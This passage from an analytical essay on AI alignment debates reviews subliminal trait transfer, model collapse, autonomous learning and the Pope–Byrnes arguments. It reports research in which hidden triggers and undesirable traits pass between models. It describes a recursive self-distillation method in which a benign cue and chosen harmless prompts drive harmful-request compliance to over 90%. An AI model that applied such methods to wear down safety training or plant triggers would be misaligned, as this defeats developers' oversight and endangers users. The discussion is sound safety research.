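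Constitutional AI is closer to rewriting prose than to generating numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested whether animal preferences could transfer through faithful paraphrases. Two of the five preferences transferred strongly, two weakly and one not at all. The experiment used one small model and tested no traits relevant to safety.

Other work suggests that models can transmit more than a fondness for animals in this way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned abilities and hidden triggers can pass between models with a shared base, which strengthens the commenter's objection about triggers. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a student model could pick up undesirable traits even when the other model acted only as a judge, scoring its answers. The researchers detected no transfer of a preference when they built the judge on a different model.

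In principle, good traits should pass on as easily as bad ones, because the theorem applies whatever δ does. But most experiments use teachers that like something, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that these experiments cannot show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept. This difference matters for alignment because a model could become preoccupied with honesty without becoming honest.

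Subliminal learning copies traits that the teacher already has, so it alone would not make values worse with each generation, but it does weaken filtering as a safeguard. The theorem's condition usually fails between major models, which developers train from scratch, but it holds when they repeatedly fine-tune one base model on its own outputs.

### Repeated rounds of self-training

Early research on repeated self-training was mostly about quality. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which models that learn from their own output first lose rare kinds of content and then get worse overall. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (2026) summarises later findings that adding new data to the old, instead of replacing it, avoids collapse, and that training stays stable if enough real data remains in the mix. Without such precautions, results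 vary. In *Break Step* (2026), five of eight models drifted slowly and three became incoherent within three generations. But a model can remain fluent while its values change, so these studies don't settle Pope's concern.

In an October 2026 experiment that tracked safety directly, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang used one model as both teacher and student (*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*). The teacher sees a request with an extra cue, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word without seeing the cue. The updated model then becomes the teacher for the next round.

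They trained two models with 14 billion weights, Phi-4 and Qwen3, on 20 harmful requests that both initially refused or answered safely. The cue was the word "Excellent". On a separate set of 440 unsafe questions, compliance rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. The models' performance on mathematics and on following instructions stayed intact. The cue "I like Owls" also greatly increased compliance, but "Do not help with my request" did not.

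This result may be consistent with Pope's first-order claim, even though training on safe answers made unsafe ones more likely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, and that repeated training amplifies the change. If so, each round teaches the student to behave like its teacher, as Pope would expect, and the harm comes from accumulation. This is the kind of second-order effect that he thought would be hard to predict, and someone who read the early training answers would have found only refusals.

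Changing the setup reduced the effect but did not remove it. When a simulated user praised the model's refusals, Qwen3's compliance still rose to as much as 64%. Training on randomly chosen harmless requests caused no misalignment, which supports Pope's view that ordinary data is usually safe. But the researchers also calculated which harmless requests would push the model towards unsafe answers, and training on those alone raised compliance to as much as 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4.

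Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, larger ones also deteriorated more, and compliance in the largest rose by 64 percentage points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think this is because larger models respond more strongly to cues. That fits Mowshowitz's warning that more capable systems will absorb more from their data, though the largest model tested was far smaller than leading models.

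These figures are closer to a worst case than a typical result, because the researchers reported the stage of training at which each model was least safe, after excluding models that had started to produce nonsense. They measured willingness to answer harmful requests, which can rise without a model acquiring harmful goals of its own. A developer who ran the same safety test between rounds would have noticed the change as it happened and could have stopped. Each round was a single small update, with no further alignment training to counteract it, so the experiment doesn't show whether drift would build up across full generations of models that each receive such training.

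## Whether AI systems can keep learning without human judgement

Self-generated data could also affect how quickly a model's abilities grow, a point Steven Byrnes raised in a 2023 comment on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He was discussing autonomous learning, meaning lasting, open-ended improvement without new human-written data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, kept improving the longer it trained. Byrnes thought human mathematicians do something similar, since a group locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics.

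Language models in 2023 could not keep learning on their own. Extra passes over the same text soon stopped helping, and Byrnes expected a model that trained endlessly on its own answers to go wrong. But he thought somebody would eventually get autonomous learning to work in a system as general as a language model, and that the result might not fit Pope's forecast of gradual, narrow gains. AlphaZero was one of the first systems of its type to work, and it became superhuman within days. A method that worked in a general system would not be limited to one field, so the gains could be broad as well as fast.

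Another commenter thought that any sudden, large improvement in algorithms would cause a fast takeoff, and saw no reason why autonomous learning should arrive more suddenly than other improvements. In the commenter's view, developers had done little work on it because learning from human text was more efficient as long as there was enough text. The commenter guessed, with little confidence, that autonomous learning would need less than 100 times as much compute as learning from human text to get the same result, and perhaps only five times as much.

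Byrnes replied by comparing two ways to spend a week looking for a good AI experiment. You could read randomly chosen papers at exactly one second per word, or you could follow promising leads, reread confusing passages and stop to think. You would learn far more the second way, but language models train in something like the first. The commenter agreed that people learn more the second way. The commenter also agreed that takeoff would be extremely fast if AI systems suddenly learned as efficiently as humans and could study 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read), which would take about 317,000 years at one token per second. But the commenter doubted that such an improvement would come all at once, and neither of them had a measurement that could settle the question.

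### Pope's training loop

Pope replied that autonomous learning needs a generator-discriminator gap, meaning that a system must judge outputs better than it produces them. AlphaZero and human mathematicians both have such a gap, because recognising a won game or a correct proof is easier than producing one. He described the process in more detail when he answered *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*:

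1. Train a model, M, on a dataset, D, so that M's outputs are about as good as the data.
2. Sample many outputs from M and score them with a classifier, C.
3. Collect the outputs that score well into a new dataset, D′.
4. Train a new model, M′, on D′ and repeat.

C can be a person, another model, or a program that runs code and scores the result. The loop keeps improving the model until C's scores stop reflecting real quality.

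The quality of the new dataset depends on how often C is wrong. Suppose a share p of M's outputs is good, and C accepts a share a of the good outputs and a share b of the bad ones. The share of D′ that is good is then

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

If 10% of outputs are good and C accepts all of them, the quality of D′ depends on how many bad outputs C also accepts. D′ is 100% good if C accepts none of the bad outputs, about 69% good if it accepts 5% of them, and about 36% good if it accepts 20%. Even 36% is a large improvement on 10%. But good outputs are rarer on harder problems, so C has to be more accurate. If one output in 1,000 is good and C accepts 5% of the bad ones, 98% of D′ is bad.

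Repeating the loop helps a lot if C's mistakes are random. If C accepts 20% of bad outputs and each new model matches its training data exactly, the share of good outputs would rise from 36% to 74% in the second round and 93% in the third. But if C accepts the same bad outputs every time, the share stays at 36%, because M′ has learned to produce only outputs that C accepts, including the bad ones.

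In his exchange with Pope, Mowshowitz argued that M will inherit C's flaws and that later rounds will probably amplify them. Developers would need a C that M cannot exploit in any round to repeat the loop safely, and he expected to find one only in rare fields such as chess.

He also doubted that judging has to be easier than producing, and thought it was enough to be able to pick out useful outputs at all. The arithmetic supports this, since the share of good outputs rises whenever a is greater than b. Pope's description of the loop also requires only this, so their views are closer than the phrase "generator-discriminator gap" suggests. They also agree that chess is unusual. Pope wrote that if people had an easy and reliable way to tell which of two scientific theories or military strategies was better, the world would look extremely different.

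### Learning by discernment

Byrnes thinks Pope underrates people's ability to judge ideas without an external check. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, he divides progress into generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building on those without limit. He thinks Pope leaves out the last two. A system that only generates ideas will fill up with nonsense unless a person sorts through the results.

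Selection can work by experiment or by what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything one knows. Natural selection uses only experiment. Mathematicians used discernment to build modern mathematics long before software could check their proofs. Their discernment also improves with practice, even when nobody supplies the right answers. In Pope's loop, this means C improves along with M.

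Byrnes himself raises the objection that the fields that rely most on discernment, such as moral philosophy and economics, have arguably made the least progress. He thinks this is partly true but overstated. A commenter strengthened the objection with the example of religion, where the best predictor of what people believe is the faith they were born into. Discernment can work without an outside check in mathematics, but there a false step often leads to a contradiction that someone can find. Where errors don't lead to detectable contradictions, a community can train its judgement on its own mistakes, as M′ does when the same bad outputs keep fooling C.

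This disagreement underlies Pope's claim that AI gains will be less general than human ones. He argues that AI systems will struggle to extend their abilities to a new field without gathering data from it, just as scientific theory can advance only so far without experiments. Byrnes replies that experiments are the fuel, while discernment is "the engine and steering wheel". Scientists need discernment to decide which experiment to run and what the result means, and some make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement. Often the data already exists in published papers, but nobody has analysed it well. If Byrnes is right, counting an AI's new datasets would greatly underestimate how much it could learn.

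A commenter on Pope's essay proposed a similar route to sudden generality. Above some level of understanding, a learner starts choosing what to study and can tell good sources from bad ones, so a model that reached this level would get far more out of the same internet data. Another commenter replied that developers could use each model to filter or write the data for the next, which would make the gain more gradual. Mowshowitz thought Pope's own explanation supported the opposite conclusion, because if humans became general through teaching and repeated improvement, AI systems that receive the same help should become more general too.

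### A designer instead of evolution

Byrnes shares Pope's low opinion of the evolutionary analogy, so he offers another. He compares the human genome to the code that developers write, and learning within a lifetime to training. He then replaces evolution with Ev, a fictional designer who is clever but not all-knowing.

Ev creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and drives such as hunger, pain and a liking for sweet food. She tests them in Africa, where they behave much as she hoped, and then leaves. When she comes back in 2025, people are eating ice cream, playing video games and taking drugs to change the appetites she gave them. Their brains are basically the same, but they have invented things that give them choices Ev never tested.

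Pope's main objection to the evolutionary analogy does not apply to this story, because the story doesn't depend on evolution's slow outer loop. It also describes an ongoing process rather than a single jump when culture began. Byrnes is confident that Ev would be even more surprised if she returned after another 100,000 years, because people would still be generating, selecting and accumulating ideas.

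Byrnes therefore still expects a sharp left turn, by which he means the change from AI systems that cannot do open-ended, autonomous learning to systems that can. The new systems' discoveries would keep putting them in situations that their developers had not foreseen. Like Soares, he thinks reality corrects false beliefs but not misplaced goals. He would bet that the transition will take longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, so it need not be as sudden as the name suggests.

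Byrnes also separates autonomous learning from AI systems doing AI research. In his analogy, AI-run research would be like early humans using selective breeding or biotechnology to produce more intelligent children. Instead, people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains. A model could similarly become far more capable by learning, without anyone designing a better model. This matters for Pope's forecast because his 88 pairs test alignment techniques against changes in how developers build and train models, not against a single model's continued learning after its developers have finished training it.

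The weakness of the Ev story is that it establishes only surprise, not harm. One commenter noted that people still avoid injury even though the dangers now include car accidents, and expected AI systems to likewise keep a rule against killing humans because training would reinforce it so strongly. Ev was also absent for 100,000 years, and Byrnes accepts that close supervision would make a large difference. He spends much of his review on whether such supervision would last.

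### Does alignment generalise further than capabilities?

Byrnes summarises the optimistic case, which he attributes to Pope and to Beren Millidge's *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). On this view, people usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. For example, Byrnes does not know how to make a super-plague, but he knows he doesn't want anyone to make one. A model that learns people's preferences can apply them to plans that nobody yet knows how to carry out, and it can ask or act cautiously when it is unsure.

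This amounts to a generator-discriminator gap for values, with human preferences as C. It works well for a super-plague, because anyone can see the outcome is bad, but less well for a plan whose consequences people cannot understand.

Optimists might expect humans to stay closely involved so they can reconsider what they want as new options appear. Byrnes agrees that this would help, but he thinks it describes how people use current models, which rely on humans for selection and accumulation. He could imagine such tools making alignment researchers 50% more productive. He did not expect them to make researchers ten times more productive, or replace them completely, until AI systems could learn autonomously, and by then the danger they were supposed to prevent would already exist. In August 2026, Anthropic's agents beat human researchers' ideas for reducing ten alignment failures, which is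 a partial counterexample, though the agents had scores showing which ideas worked.

Another possibility is that a model with good motives would keep them while it learned and use its new abilities only for its assigned task. Byrnes considers this neither safe by default nor hopeless. He worries that a model able to rethink a technical problem could also rethink how to satisfy its own drives, as people did when they invented video games.

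Byrnes would not be satisfied even if AIs stayed obedient. Governments fund research on dangerous viruses, and an obedient AI would help them do it, though Byrnes believes the risks far outweigh the benefits. An AI that tried to talk them out of it would need good judgement of its own, which it could not get simply by learning the preferences of the people it was trying to persuade. This is a serious problem, but it differs from the sharp left turn because it arises even if the AI stays aligned.

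Developers also have better tools than Ev. Commenters pointed out that language models learn from judges' decisions, philosophy books and millions of accounts of how people felt, whereas Ev's drives were crude. One argued that goals expressed as concepts should carry over to new situations better than drives tied to the senses. Byrnes had already considered giving an AI explicit goals, and said only that such plans are "not completely certain to cause human extinction". He is doubtful because nobody has seen such a goal survive unlimited learning. Good behaviour in today's models therefore cannot refute him, but he also has no direct evidence that such goals would fail.

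### What models learn when answers can be checked

Since late 2024, developers have heavily used a form of Pope's loop, reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Here C is an answer key or a set of software tests, and training strengthens the chains of thought that lead to correct results. Byrnes noted in January 2025 that OpenAI's o1, which he believed had been trained this way, had also improved on new problems in science and mathematics. He had heard that such models had become slightly worse at poetry.

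This training prompted a commenter on Pope's essay to ask whether long chains of thought bring back the evolution analogy. The person who replied thought the comparison was unclear, because an animal's lifetime could correspond to one chain or to all the chains in training.

Unlike evolution, developers can train on what a chain of thought contains. The same person expected them to lose this advantage because human language is not the best medium for every problem. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes that worry more pressing. But this training does not recreate the waste in Pope's account of evolution. When a chain of thought succeeds, gradient descent puts some of what worked into the weights, where the next attempt can use it.

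AI has since improved greatly in fields where answers can be checked. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems with answers that software can check. In early 2025, Byrnes wrote that no AI had proved a long-standing conjecture on its own. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra has since helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics.

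Results of this kind show that AI can help extend mathematics without new experimental data. Pope had named proof as a field where the loop should make a lot of progress, so the results are less of a problem for him than they seem. They also don't show how the model learned to do this. It could have learned from human-written mathematics, from practice on checkable problems, or through something like the discernment Byrnes describes.

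Research planning is a better test of discernment, because no program can determine which project is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final set contains 92 pairs of proposals with clearly different scores that the researchers were strongly confident in. Baig and colleagues estimated that another human would agree with the researchers' preferred proposal 77% of the time.

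The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with researchers 60% of the time. Almost all the others were statistically close to the 50% expected from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of agents. If developers used Fable 5 as C and kept its choice from each pair, about 40% of the proposals they kept would be the ones researchers liked less, compared with about 23% if humans were the judges.

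Fable 5's mistakes may also have followed a pattern. It scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each proposal answers it. Eighteen pairs are too few to be sure, but repeated rounds of training would not remove a consistent bias of this kind.

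TASTE measures agreement with researchers, not which projects would have succeeded, so a model with better judgement than theirs could also score badly. The researchers often disagreed about what good safety research looks like, and estimated agreement between them was only 53% before the discussions and the filtering for confidence. This is also a problem for the optimistic argument about alignment, which relies on people recognising a good outcome when they see one.

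The low scores fit Pope's view that progress depends on something reliable to learn from, and they provide no evidence that ability in mathematics automatically brings good judgement elsewhere. Baig and colleagues thought future models could close the gap. Each model's score had a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.
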